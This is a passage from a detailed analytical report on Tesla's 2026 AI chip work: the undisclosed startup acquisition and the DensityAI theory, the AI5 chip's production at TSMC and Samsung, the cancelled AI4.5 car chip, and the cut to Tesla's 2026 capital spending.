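Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, suggested in two posts on X on 28 April, five days after the deal came to light, that Tesla had bought DensityAI. Basenor's *Tesla's $2B AI Hardware Acquisition* (2026), a blog post from a shop that sells Tesla accessories, reproduces his posts and sets out the argument. DensityAI's leaders and more than 20 of its staff came from Dojo, and the company was developing the kind of data-centre hardware that Tesla needed.

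The payment terms also seemed to fit, because people who leave Tesla generally lose stock awards they have not yet earned, and a large new award would be a natural way to persuade them to return.

The timing was also plausible, because Tesla was just starting to think about Dojo 3 and could have staffed it quickly by rehiring the people who built the first Dojo.

All of this evidence was circumstantial. Basenor called the theory "informed speculation" and noted that neither company had confirmed it. The payment terms would suit almost any young hardware company whose product nobody uses yet. By July, Lambert was writing in Electrek that the idea came from "market speculation", without mentioning his own posts.

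The patent that Tesla acquired is weak evidence against the theory that the startup was DensityAI. US patents usually take about two years from application to grant, and DensityAI was at most about two years old when Tesla agreed to the deal. But DensityAI could have paid for a faster examination or bought a patent from someone else.

### The evidence against DensityAI

In July, after completing its purchase, Tesla lost its senior director of AI hardware design, Shishuang Sun, to DensityAI. Electrek's *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* cites his LinkedIn profile, which gives his new role as "Packaging and System Hardware". DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026) also reported the move.

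If Tesla had owned DensityAI, Sun would only have moved within Tesla. That is possible, because a company hiding an acquisition might keep using the startup's name, and people who joined it might then put that name on their profiles. Sun's move counts against the theory but doesn't disprove it.

Lambert seems to have dropped the idea. His August article about Sun calls DensityAI a competitor and does not mention that Tesla might own it. He had used similar language a year earlier, when Electrek's *Tesla’s Dojo supercomputer looks dead as more execs leave for competing startup* reported the end of Dojo, but "competitor" would be an odd word for a company he still believed Tesla had bought.

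The strongest evidence came in September, when The Information's *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation*, citing two people with knowledge of the discussions, reported that DensityAI was in advanced talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Eastmoney's *AI芯片初创企业DensityAI正进入融资谈判后期 投后估值接近100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a media report, added that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to lead the investment. DensityAI's managers had also told potential investors that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had agreed to buy the startup's chips if they met performance targets.

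A startup that Tesla wholly owns cannot raise money this way unless Tesla gives up part of it. The $10 billion valuation makes Tesla's ownership of DensityAI even less likely, because it is about five times the most that Tesla could pay under its deal and 45 times the $222 million it promised unconditionally. Amazon would also be a strange customer for a secret Tesla subsidiary, because it owns Zoox, a rival robotaxi company.

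These reports rely on anonymous sources, and Eastmoney may have been summarising The Information's article, so the two may amount to one piece of evidence. But if DensityAI was negotiating with venture investors in September, it was almost certainly still independent then, whether or not it got the money.

According to the July filing, Tesla "acquired an AI hardware company". This contradicts the idea that Tesla bought only one patent from DensityAI and hired a few of its engineers. The same sentence in the filing includes the term "asset acquisition", but this is an accounting term and does not change the fact that it describes the purchase of a company.

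So Tesla almost certainly did not buy DensityAI. In that case, it agreed to pay up to $1.95 billion for an outside team less than a year after losing a group of engineers. Investors were preparing to value those engineers' new company at $10 billion.

### Other guesses, and where the name might appear

Other guesses in April were about the type of company. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, suggested a chip-packaging startup or a maker of fast connections between chips, according to Doolpa's *Tesla Buries $2 Billion AI Hardware Acquisition in a Single 10-Q Sentence* (2026). One Electrek reader advised looking for a struggling company owned by Musk or one of his cousins. The reader's only evidence was Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, and Tesla would generally have to disclose a large deal with a company its chief executive owned.

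Patent records could reveal the startup's name. The US patent office keeps a public register of changes in ownership, and buyers usually record their purchases there to protect themselves against rival claims. But if Tesla bought the whole company, the patent could stay in the startup's name, with no transfer to record.

Tesla's next annual report might not name the startup either. Listed companies attach a list of their subsidiaries but may leave out small ones. The $222 million of acquired technology is 0.14% of the $157.5 billion in total assets that Tesla reported at the end of September, far below the level at which it would have to list the startup. The employees' online profiles may be a better source, since people who work openly for Tesla have less reason to keep the secret.

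### What the filings reveal about the technology

Tesla has disclosed only that it acquired a patent and related "developed technology", and that most of the payment depends on staff staying, on "successful deployment", or on both.

The word "developed" suggests that the startup probably had a finished design or a working prototype, although Tesla's wording does not prove this. When a company buys unfinished research in an asset acquisition, US accounting rules generally require it to record the cost as an expense immediately, unless it could also use the research for something else. Tesla instead recorded the startup's technology as an asset.

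Electrek inferred from the deployment condition that nobody had yet used the technology at scale. The accounting is consistent with this, since the technology may work in a laboratory but still have to be made reliable in a Tesla product. The payments for staying suggest that Tesla needed the startup's engineers to do that work.

The single patent suggests that the startup more likely had one main invention, such as a way to connect chips, than a complete processor with many new parts. This evidence is weak because chip companies also protect their designs as trade secrets, so a startup with a whole processor might own only one patent.

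### Where the technology could fit

In April, Electrek suggested four types of company that Tesla might have bought: a chip designer, a packaging or interconnect company, a maker of AI accelerators, or a company whose inventions would help Terafab. The table is based on Tesla's published plans and adds memory, which limits the speed of AI5. Tesla has not confirmed any of these uses or defined "successful deployment".

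| Technology | Tesla project it could serve | What "successful deployment" might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inference circuits | AI6, or servers built from Tesla's chips | Tesla ships chips containing the circuits in robots, cars or servers |
| Training chip | Dojo 3 | A cluster trains Tesla's networks |
| Memory | AI6 or a later chip | Tesla ships processors with the new memory |
| Links between chips | Dojo 3, or AI6 in data centres | Many chips work together on one training run |
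| Packaging | AI6, Dojo 3 or the research factory | Tesla or a supplier packages chips this way in volume |
| Manufacturing process | The research factory, then Terafab | The method produces working chips repeatedly |

#### Inference circuits

An inference startup might have a more efficient way to run a trained neural network. Tesla sent AI5 to its foundries the same month it agreed to the purchase, too late to add new circuits to that version of the chip. AI6 would be the first realistic opportunity to do so, and Tesla did not expect to produce it before late 2027.

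Tesla already had an experienced team for this work and had designed its own accelerators since its first car chip. Buying an outside accelerator would reverse that approach, but a startup could have supplied a supporting block instead.

The startup might instead make servers for Tesla's existing chips. Electrek reported in July that Tesla had suggested placing "megapods" of its chips at its Supercharger stations, where they could use the charging network's power connections. Tesla could then deploy the servers before AI6, but it had not linked the purchase to the megapods.

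#### A training chip

Tesla had a clearer need for a training chip. A startup with a finished one could save it years of work on Dojo 3.

Even with a working chip, Tesla's engineers would have to adapt their training software, connect thousands of processors and keep long training runs going when some processors failed. The first Dojo took about five years from the start of chip development to production work. A milestone that required a complete training cluster would therefore be hard to reach quickly.

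#### Memory

A chip's memory bandwidth is the number of data wires to its memory times the amount of data each wire carries per second. A memory stack with 1,024 data wires, each carrying 6.4 billion bits a second, supplies 819 gigabytes a second.

Placing memory on top of a processor makes room for many more connections between them. With 20,000 connections, each carrying only 1 billion bits a second, the processor would receive 2,500 gigabytes a second, compared with the figure of about 1,100 that Musk's numbers imply for AI5. In the earlier example of a driving network with 4 gigabytes of weights, one step of reasoning would take 1.6 milliseconds instead of 3.6.

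In a stack of this kind, the processor heats the memory above it, and hot memory loses its stored charge faster. The stack may also hold less data than AI5's 12 memory packages, because it has to fit over the processor, while those packages sit around it.

Stacked memory would fit Tesla's plan to make logic and memory together, and it could help Optimus react faster. But it would need a processor with matching connections, so AI5 could not use it without a redesign.

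#### Links between chips

In a common form of training, every chip holds a copy of the network and works on different examples. The chips then have to combine the adjustments each calculated. For a network with 4 billion weights and two bytes per adjustment, each chip's adjustments take up 8 gigabytes. A standard way of combining them requires each chip to send about 16 gigabytes in every round.

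If AI5's PCIe connection carries 80 gigabytes a second, sending 16 gigabytes takes 0.2 seconds. If the calculation takes 0.1 seconds and the chips cannot do both at once, they spend two-thirds of their time exchanging data. With a link ten times as fast, they would spend one-sixth of their time on it. Real systems lose less time because they exchange some of the data during the calculation.

Better links between chips would address the main weakness of Musk's plan to use similar chips in robots and data centres. A startup might provide these links with fast electrical circuits or optical fibres. Tesla would probably have to build the connection into AI6 or Dojo 3, because an external device added to AI5 would still be limited by PCIe. Deployment might then mean that Tesla had trained a large neural network on its own linked chips.

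#### Packaging

Besides joining bare chips, packaging has to supply them with power and carry away their heat. Supplying power is difficult because AI processors use a low voltage and so need a very large current. A processor that draws 1,000 watts at one volt needs 1,000 amperes. The power lost on the way to the chip is the current squared times the resistance, so a path with a resistance of only 50 millionths of an ohm wastes 50 watts.

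One solution is to shorten the path by putting the power converter directly under the processor. Halving the resistance in the example would save 25 watts per processor, or 2.5 megawatts across 100,000 processors. Sun worked on these vertical power modules, packaging and cooling at Tesla. Electrek called packaging and system integration the chip industry's "real bottleneck".

Sun's departure made outside packaging expertise more valuable to Tesla, but his move to DensityAI is not evidence of why Tesla made the deal, because he joined only after the purchase had closed. Tesla's plan to package chips at its research factory is better evidence. Tesla could start testing a new packaging method there on existing chips before AI6 was ready, though some methods would require changes to the chips.

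#### A manufacturing process

The startup could also have invented a new way to make chips, perhaps a new material or a cheaper method of printing circuits, which Tesla could test at the research factory. In the filing that disclosed the purchase, Tesla also wrote that it was expanding its manufacturing "to include semiconductor fabrication", both independently and with partners, but it did not connect this expansion to the purchase.

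A successful experiment might not count as deployment, because Tesla might require the process to make working chips at an acceptable cost, first at the research factory and then at Terafab. On Musk's schedule, Terafab could not do that before the second half of 2028.

If the startup's technology was a manufacturing process, Tesla and SpaceX would also have another issue to settle over Terafab, because only Tesla's shareholders were paying for the startup.

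### Which explanation fits best

The evidence slightly favours links, packaging or memory. Each could rest on one main invention and would help Tesla use its chips in data centres, a use Musk emphasised in the month of the deal. A complete training chip is also plausible because Tesla did not have one, but a single patent and "developed technology" fit a narrower invention a little better.

The startup's technology seems less likely to be inference circuits, because Tesla already had its own designs and engineers. A manufacturing process would suit the research factory, but "AI hardware company" would be an odd description of a business that invents chipmaking methods.

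The price complicates this ranking. If a new component cut the cost of Tesla's AI computing by 10%, Tesla would have to buy about $19.5 billion of computing, at the old prices, to recover the full $1.95 billion price. That is more than three-quarters of its $25 billion budget for 2026. A component could justify the full price only if it saved much more than 10%, Tesla used it for many years, or Musk's forecasts for robots and data centres came true.

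The milestones determine how well the conditional payment protects shareholders. If deployment means using the technology in thousands of robots or in a full training cluster, Tesla will have good evidence of its value before paying. If a small first installation is enough, Tesla could owe most of the $1.73 billion before knowing whether the technology saves money.

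## July to December 2026: getting AI5 into production

Any technology Tesla gained from the startup came too late for AI5, whose design was already finished. Tesla spent the rest of 2026 preparing the chip for production. TSMC is to make it on a 3-nanometre process, and Samsung on a 2-nanometre process at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. By December Tesla expected volume production in the second quarter of 2027, but Musk had decided to use the chips in robots and data centres and keep AI4 in cars.

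### One design, two foundries

In July 2025 Musk assigned AI5 to TSMC and AI6 to Samsung. A few months later both companies were due to make AI5. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed a Korean report that TSMC would use N3E, a version of its 3-nanometre process. It cited Musk as saying that TSMC would make the chip in Arizona and Samsung would make it in Taylor.

Tesla chose two suppliers mainly to secure enough chips. Musk wanted more AI5 chips than Tesla's products would need, and TSMC's advanced factories were filling up with orders for AI data centres. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the shortage may push TSMC's customers towards Samsung and Intel, even though TSMC has better technology. Samsung had a new plant with few customers and a long contract with Tesla. A second supplier also gives Tesla some protection if one foundry has problems,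 and a stronger position in price negotiations.

The drawback is that one foundry cannot print another's layout. Tesla's engineers can reuse the top-level description of what each circuit does, but nearly everything below it depends on the process. Design software turns the description into logic gates, chosen from a library of ready-made cells that each foundry supplies. Engineers then arrange the cells, wire them together and check that every signal arrives within one clock tick, which lasts half a nanosecond at two gigahertz. Another foundry's cells have different sizes and delays, so the engineers have to repeat all of these steps. The chip's built-in memory and external connections also need a separate version for each process, and each foundry needs its own masks, samples and qualification tests.

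The two versions also use different transistors, according to Jin (2026) in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*, published on the Russian technology site iXBT. TSMC's version uses FinFETs, in which the gate covers three sides of an upright fin of silicon. Samsung's uses gate-all-around transistors, the low-leakage type also planned for Intel's 14A. Jin expects the two chips to differ in cost and performance. Samsung's 2-nanometre process is not necessarily a full generation ahead of TSMC's 3-nanometre one, so we can't tell from the node names which chip will be better.

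| | TSMC version | Samsung version |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 3 nm | 2 nm |
| Transistors | FinFET | Gate-all-around |
| Planned site | Arizona | Taylor, Texas |
| Physical design | With Global Unichip (GUC), a TSMC affiliate | Samsung adapted Tesla's design to its process |
| Tape-out | About April 2026 | About July 2026 |

Musk said there are two versions because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). Tesla wants its software to behave identically on both, which is realistic because chips built from the same logical design carry out the same instructions and get the same answers. They may still differ in size, power consumption and top speed. A robot has to decide how to keep its balance within a fixed time, so if one version is slower, Tesla must write its software for that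 version or send it to data centres, where a small delay matters less.

Apple did something similar in 2015, when Samsung and TSMC made the iPhone 6s processor on different processes. Apple said battery life differed by 2% to 3% between the two versions.

Tesla has not disclosed what the second version cost. If engineering, masks and testing added $200 million, that would be $100 a chip over two million chips, or $10 over 20 million. Using two foundries therefore makes much more sense if Optimus sells in the numbers Musk expects. Splitting the orders also gives each foundry less practice, which can make it slower to find and fix defects.

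### Samsung's tape-out and its yield

The public learned that Samsung's version of AI5 had taped out from a LinkedIn post by James Kim, an engineer in Samsung's foundry business. Kim added that the Taylor plant would make the chip on the company's newest 2-nanometre process. He deleted the post after news outlets reported on it. Samsung declined to comment, according to Nam's article of 13 July.

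Judging by the post, the milestone Musk announced in April was probably the tape-out of TSMC's version. Tesla had finished its own design by then and thanked both foundries, but Samsung still had to fit the design to its process. Tom's Hardware put Samsung's tape-out several months after TSMC's, and Jin put the gap at about a quarter. This doesn't explain the Korean marking on the chip in Musk's April photo. Either a Korean company packaged a chip that TSMC had made, or Samsung had already produced an earlier test version.

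Nam wrote that Kim's post supported a market assumption that more than 60% of Samsung's 2-nanometre chips now worked. The post is weak evidence for this because a tape-out shows which process a customer has chosen rather than how many chips work, and Samsung had reportedly chosen 2-nanometre for AI5 by November 2025.

The 60% figure also means little without the size of the chip it describes. If it describes a phone processor of one square centimetre, the yield formula gives a defect rate of about 0.5 per square centimetre. At that rate, only 11% of chips as large as AI5 would be free of defects, or about 14 per wafer. If the figure describes chips of AI5's size, a wafer would hold nearly 80 good ones. Tesla can use some defective chips if it has built in spare circuits, but the difference would still greatly affect the cost of each chip.

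Samsung's Taylor plant had AI5 in trial production by late October, according to IT之家's *弃用AI改称SI* (2026). This Chinese report is mainly about Tesla's decision to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in its product names, so AI5 may go on sale as SI5.

### From mid-2027 to the second quarter

On the July earnings call, Musk said that AI5 was "hopefully" going into production around the middle of 2027 (transcript, Tesla 2026). In the Korean press, 황 reported this more firmly, writing that Musk expected full mass production by then.

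At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk gave a slightly earlier estimate for volume production, around the second quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He again argued for Terafab on the grounds that existing suppliers could not make enough chips for Optimus. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) adds that Tesla expected to start commissioning machines at its research factory in the first half of 2027 and to have 400 megawatts of training computers by the end of 2026.

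Volume production in the second quarter of 2027 is possible but early. It usually begins 12 to 18 months after tape-out, which would be between April and October 2027 for TSMC's version and between July 2027 and January 2028 for Samsung's.

TSMC's Arizona plant for 3-nanometre chips is not due to start volume production until the second half of 2027. To meet Musk's date, Tesla would therefore need either early wafers from TSMC's factories in Taiwan or an unusually quick start from Samsung in Texas.

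### Global Unichip and the 3-nanometre shortage

A less optimistic account appeared in late November on the Pakistani site Paktechstan. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GUC had secured the AI5 project and that large-scale use in Tesla's cars might have to wait until 2028. The article summarised a TrendForce report, which in turn summarised a story in the *Commercial Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper that cited unnamed people in the supply chain, so the three reports count as one piece of evidence.

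GUC is a design-service company that turns a customer's logic design into a layout for TSMC's processes and then arranges manufacturing. In July, Jin had already named it as Tesla's partner on AI5. The newspaper's new claim in November was that GUC would get far more 3-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2027 than before, but still too few for all its customers. The newspaper expected GUC to serve Google and Microsoft first.

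The shortage is plausible. In May, SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026) had already reported a TrendForce forecast of one. But the shortage affects only TSMC's version of AI5. The November account doesn't explain why Samsung, which Tesla hired as a second foundry for this kind of situation, could not make up the difference with its 2-nanometre chips.

The account also fits Musk's schedule better than the headlines suggest, because the two dates refer to different stages. The first samples came in 2026, and Musk expects volume production, when a foundry makes chips for sale in quantity, in the second quarter of 2027. Large-scale use in cars would come later, because Tesla wants several hundred thousand finished boards in stock before it switches a car production line. A stock of 300,000 boards with two chips each would take about 7,000 wafers at the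 illustrative defect rate of 0.1 per square centimetre. If Optimus and the data centres left 1,000 wafers a month for cars, building that stock would take seven months. So even without a shortage at TSMC, cars would probably not use AI5 in large numbers before 2028.

### What Tesla promised for AI5

The outcomes in the table are as of early December 2026.

| Date | Statement by Musk or Tesla | Outcome |
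|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI5 in cars by the second half of 2025 | Missed; the chip had not reached tape-out |
| July 2025 | Design finished | Tape-out came nine months later |
| November 2025 | Samples and a few units in 2026, full production in 2027 | Samples made; full production not yet due |
| January 2026 | AI5 will make the cars "almost perfect" | Abandoned by November |
| March 2026 | AI5 will go into the Robotaxi | A month later Musk gave Optimus and data centres priority |
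| July 2026 | Production "hopefully" around mid-2027 | Not yet due; moved slightly earlier in December |
| October 2026 | AI5 in Optimus in about April 2027 | Not yet due |
| 22 November 2026 | Cars will stay on AI4 | Unchanged, though Tesla was reportedly studying AI5 for cars |
| 3 December 2026 | Volume production around the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

*Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) includes the January, October and November statements. TrendForce also cited a Korean report that Tesla had originally scheduled mass production for 2026.

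Almost all of the delay arose before Tesla finished the design. The target year for full production has not changed since November 2025, which is a good sign, though the product the chip was for changed in 2026. Some risk remains. Tesla's first car chip took nineteen months to get from tape-out to customers, and at that pace TSMC's AI5 would reach products in November 2027 and Samsung's in February 2028.

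Tesla also has to get through testing and early production without two of its senior chip people. Pete Bannon, who ran the inference chips and Dojo, left in 2025, but his team completed AI5 without him. Shishuang Sun's move to DensityAI came at a more awkward time. He worked on packaging, and a Tesla roadmap from November describes AI5 as a module with several chips in one package, according to 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026).

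### Cars in 2027

On 22 November an X user asked Musk when new cars would get AI5. "It's going to Optimus," he replied, adding that AI4 was enough for "superhuman driving". At that point Tesla still planned a modest upgrade for its cars, an improved AI4. Musk had called it AI4+ in April, but by November he was calling it AI4.5, a name Tesla had also used for a computer already in some Model Ys.

Ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that Musk had scrapped the AI4.5 chip. *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Tesla had switched the chip to LPDDR5X memory to save energy, and that the chip then could not move data fast enough. Tesla did not confirm the cancellation.

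The bandwidth figures make the problem plausible. SemiAnalysis's figure of 224 gigabytes a second for AI4 is consistent with 128 data wires that each carry 14 billion bits a second. LPDDR5X carries at most about 9.6 billion per wire, so the same 128 wires would supply only 154 gigabytes a second. In the earlier example of a network with 4 gigabytes of weights, each step of reasoning would take 26 milliseconds instead of 18. Tesla could add wires, but that would mean a larger redesign of a chip that was supposed to be a small improvement.

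Musk had anticipated part of this. When he cut AI4.5's memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes in November because of high prices, he said the cut would matter little because bandwidth limited the chip more than capacity did. In *"메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설*, 박 (2026) reported this for iNews24, along with Tesla's statement that memory prices had roughly doubled the cost of making AI4.

Tesla is now studying whether to adapt AI5 or AI6 for cars, possibly with extra safeguards, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026). 快科技's *特斯拉自研芯片受阻* (2026) mentions a simpler, low-power version as a third option. Power is an obstacle because the November roadmap puts AI5 at 250 to 800 watts, depending on use, and 800 watts would take about 5% of an electric car's energy at motorway speed. AI6 would mean a long wait, because 快科技 does not expect it before 2029 or 2030.

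People who buy a Tesla in 2027 will almost certainly get AI4. Owners of older Hardware 3 cars are worse off. In July Musk said Tesla would want to give them either the improved AI4 or AI5, but apparently the improved AI4 has been cancelled and AI5 is reserved for robots. Unless Tesla changes its plans again, these owners will get an ordinary AI4 or wait longer. Tesla will also pay the higher price of memory for every computer it replaces.

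### Optimus in 2027

Tesla has more time to get AI5 into its Optimus robot. It started building Optimus in Fremont in October 2026, before AI5 was available in quantity, and expects production at scale only around the fourth quarter of 2027. According to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), deliveries to outside customers should begin around the end of 2027. If AI5 reaches the robot in April 2027 as planned, it will arrive about six months before Tesla needs large numbers of the chip.

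Tesla's target for the end of 2027 does not support Musk's argument that foundries cannot make enough chips for Optimus. Faisal gives the target as up to 20,000 robots a week. With two AI5 chips in each robot, Tesla would need about 2,000 wafers a month at the illustrative defect rate, or 12,000 if only 11% of the chips worked. Samsung's yield therefore matters a lot, because 2,000 wafers is a small order for a large foundry, while 12,000 would be expensive and hard to get at short notice.

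Memory may be the tighter limit. 박 reports that Tesla cut AI5's planned memory from 144 gigabytes to 72, then settled on 96, to lower costs and secure enough memory for Optimus. In July Musk thanked the memory maker Micron for a "very significant allocation" but did not give its size.

If AI5 were delayed by up to two quarters, Tesla would therefore lose little robot production, because it does not expect to build many robots before the chip arrives. After a longer delay, Tesla would have to slow the Fremont line or keep fitting the robots with an older chip, which would limit how much they could do without a connection to a larger AI.

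## July to October 2026: what Tesla spent, and the cut to $20 billion

Tesla spent less than it had planned while it was preparing AI5 for production. It spent $13.01 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, and on 21 October it cut its forecast for the year from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion. Most of the figures below come from Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (2026).

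| Billions of dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 2.49 | 5.79 | 4.73 | 13.01 |
| Cash from operations | 3.93 | 4.70 | 6.26 | 14.89 |
| Free cash flow | 1.44 | −1.09 | 1.53 | 1.88 |
| Unpaid equipment and construction bills at the end of the period | 2.8 | 2.63 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

To reach the April budget, Tesla had to spend an average of at least $7.5 billion a quarter over the last three quarters of the year. It spent $10.5 billion in the second and third quarters combined, about $4.5 billion less than that pace required. The shortfall was almost as much as the $5 billion it cut from the budget three weeks after the third quarter ended.

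### July: record spending and plans to borrow

Tesla spent $5.79 billion in the second quarter, its most in any quarter, according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026). On the earnings call on 22 July, Tesla (2026) repeated its forecast of more than $25 billion for the year, and Taneja said spending would rise further in the second half. To reach $25 billion, Tesla would have had to spend an average of almost $8.4 billion in each of the two remaining quarters.

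A Barclays analyst asked whether Tesla was holding back because faster spending would be inefficient. Musk replied that he had told his staff to spend "as fast as we can without it being too wasteful". He would accept some waste to finish projects sooner because he thought this would make Tesla more valuable overall.

Suppose a factory will earn $200 million a year. Paying contractors an extra $100 million to open it a year early is worthwhile, but only if customers are ready to buy what it makes. As in April, Tesla's battery plants met that condition more clearly than its Optimus lines did.

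Taneja also said Tesla was arranging debt facilities for up to $30 billion. A facility is a lender's commitment to provide money on request, so Tesla would owe nothing until it borrowed. Tesla hardly needed the money for 2026, since it had about $45 billion in cash and short-term investments. The facilities make more sense for later years, because Taneja expected capex to grow for another "two or three years".

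Tesla's shares fell more than 13% the next morning. Profit was a bigger surprise than spending. Revenue beat analysts' estimate by about 7%, but adjusted earnings of 33 cents a share were more than 38% below what they had expected. Overspending does not explain the fall, because analysts had expected capex of $6.4 billion and Taneja had warned in April that free cash flow would turn negative.

Tesla was selling more but earning less on each sale. Its gross margin on energy products, the share of revenue left after the cost of making them, fell from 39.5% in the first quarter to 20.4%. Taneja attributed the drop to a $240 million warranty charge, lower prices for large batteries and the end of tariff benefits that had added more than $200 million in the first quarter. Net income overstated the performance of the underlying business because it included a $1 billion gain on Tesla's SpaceX shares.

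### October: the forecast falls to $20 billion

Reports differ on how Tesla announced the cut. Lambert found it in the quarterly report that Tesla filed on 21 October and noted that it was missing from the shareholder letter released the same day. 财联社, a Chinese financial news agency, reported in *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026) that Tesla announced the cut on its earnings call, and quoted an explanation from Taneja.

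Tesla almost certainly did both. 东方财富网's one-line news flash, *特斯拉将2026年资本支出目标下调至200亿美元* (2026), is timestamped 05:53 on 22 October in Beijing, which was 5:53 p.m. on 21 October in New York. Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (2026) lists the call as scheduled for 5:30 p.m., so the flash appeared about when Taneja would have been giving his opening remarks.

The wording also differs slightly. In the filing, Tesla expects capex "to be in excess of $20 billion", so $20 billion is a minimum, while Reuters' *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026) gives the forecast as "roughly" $20 billion.

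With $13.01 billion already spent, Tesla would have had to spend about $12 billion in the last three months of the year to meet the old forecast, more than twice its quarterly record. The new forecast requires about $7 billion, which is still 21% above the record, so Tesla could miss that one too. If it only matched its record, it would spend $18.8 billion for the year.

Taneja said the savings would come from managing capital efficiently, and that Tesla planned to pay for capex mainly with cash from its operations. Paying with operating cash doesn't explain why Tesla needs to spend less, but the new budget does fit that plan well. Covering the full $20 billion would take about $5.1 billion of operating cash in the fourth quarter, close to the quarterly average for the year, while covering $25 billion would take about $10.1 billion.

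Some of the third-quarter cash will be hard to repeat. About $2.6 billion of it came from changes in working capital, the money tied up in things like unsold cars and customers' unpaid bills, minus what Tesla owes its suppliers. Tesla delivered 22,000 more cars than it built that quarter, which turned inventory into cash, but it can't keep delivering more cars than it builds. Without the change in working capital, free cash flow would have been about minus $1.1 billion.

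In the filing, Tesla attributed its 2026 spending to "SI initiatives", including data centres and other computing infrastructure. SI ("super intelligence") is Tesla's new name for AI, and the category is as broad as the "AI initiatives" in its earlier reports. It also covers factory expansion and "company-operated SI-enabled assets", which would include Robotaxis, so it does not show how much Tesla spent on chips.

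### Bills Tesla had not yet paid

Capex excludes equipment and construction that Tesla has received but not yet paid for. Tesla owed $3.67 billion for these at the end of September, up from $2.63 billion three months earlier and $1.63 billion a year earlier.

Tesla's cash capex fell by 18% between the second and third quarters, but the value of the equipment and construction work it received rose slightly. That value, estimated by adding the change in unpaid bills to capex, is a better measure of how much Tesla was building. In the second quarter Tesla paid $5.79 billion and its unpaid bills fell by about $0.2 billion, so it received roughly $5.6 billion of equipment and construction work. In the third quarter it paid $4.73 billion and its unpaid bills rose by $1.04 billion, so it received about $5.8 billion.

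Tesla's heavy building also shows on its balance sheet, where property, plant and equipment rose from $40.6 billion at the start of the year to $50.6 billion at the end of September, even after depreciation.

Late payment can still explain only a small part of the lower forecast. Unpaid bills had grown by about $0.9 billion since the end of March, just before Tesla set the $25 billion budget. They would have to reach nearly $8 billion by the end of December for late payment alone to explain a $5 billion cut. Tesla must therefore have been doing less in 2026 than it had planned, or doing it more cheaply.

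### Why Tesla spent less

Taneja attributed the cut to efficiency, which would mean that Tesla was completing the same projects for about a fifth less money. That would be a large saving, and it fits poorly with Musk's instruction in July to put speed ahead of efficiency. Efficiency also would not explain why Optimus production began in October instead of July or August.

Delay fits the evidence better. In July Taneja said that Tesla acts as its own general contractor on almost all its construction sites because it is building so much. Its managers therefore have to oversee construction of a robot factory, battery plants, data centres and a chip factory at the same time, and a shortage of people or parts can slow several of these projects at once. S&P Global found that Tesla's capex had fallen short of analysts' estimates for eight quarters in a row up to June. It fell short again in the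 third quarter, when the average estimate was $7.5 billion, according to Reuters.

A few late deliveries could also push a lot of spending into 2027. AI data centres cost very roughly $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt of power, so if computers for 50 megawatts arrived in January instead of December, $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion would be delayed.

J.P. Morgan's analysts also treated the cut as a delay, according to Reuters' *Tesla drops as spending pullback clouds AI, robotics ambitions* (2026). They wrote that it would help Tesla's cash position in the short term but might delay investments its long-term plans depend on.

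Others suspected that Tesla had become less ambitious. Ryan Lee of Direxion, which sells funds tied to Tesla's shares, said the lower capex suggested "less of an 'all-in' approach" to AI than he would expect from Musk. Reuters pointed out that saving cash would strengthen Tesla before a possible merger with SpaceX, whose business needs far more capital. But Tesla had already fallen behind on its planned spending in the second quarter, before the companies confirmed any talks, so the merger is at most part of the explanation.

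Tesla's stated plans had barely changed. In July Taneja said that capex would grow because of Robotaxis, Optimus, a chip factory, solar manufacturing and AI computing. 金融界's *特斯拉CFO：未来几年资本开支会继续扩张* (2026) reports that he named the same five areas in October. 刘 adds that Musk still presented Robotaxi, Optimus and Terafab as Tesla's main sources of long-term growth. Tesla had not announced lower capacity targets for any of these projects, though it could have scaled some back without saying so.

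Delays to Tesla's projects most likely explain the difference, though perhaps $1 billion of it came from unpaid bills.

| Possible reason for the cut | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Cheaper construction | Factories open on time at their planned capacity, and Tesla never has to spend the missing $5 billion |
| Later payment | Unpaid bills jump at the end of 2026 and fall early in 2027 |
| Late deliveries or construction | Opening dates slip, and the missing spending appears in 2027 |
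| A smaller plan | Tesla lowers capacity targets, cancels orders or writes off unfinished projects |

Tesla's annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, should include the year-end figure for unpaid bills and any large write-offs.

#### Whether Tesla cut a chip project

Tesla did not say what it would spend less on, according to Reuters, and no chip project is known to have shrunk. The cut returned the forecast to its January level, from before Tesla added the research chip factory, solar equipment and extra AI computing, but Taneja still named all three areas in October.

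The research factory could not account for the whole cut, because Musk expected it to cost only about $3 billion. Some of the machines Tesla has ordered for it may not arrive until 2027, so part of the cost could have moved out of 2026 without any change to the project.

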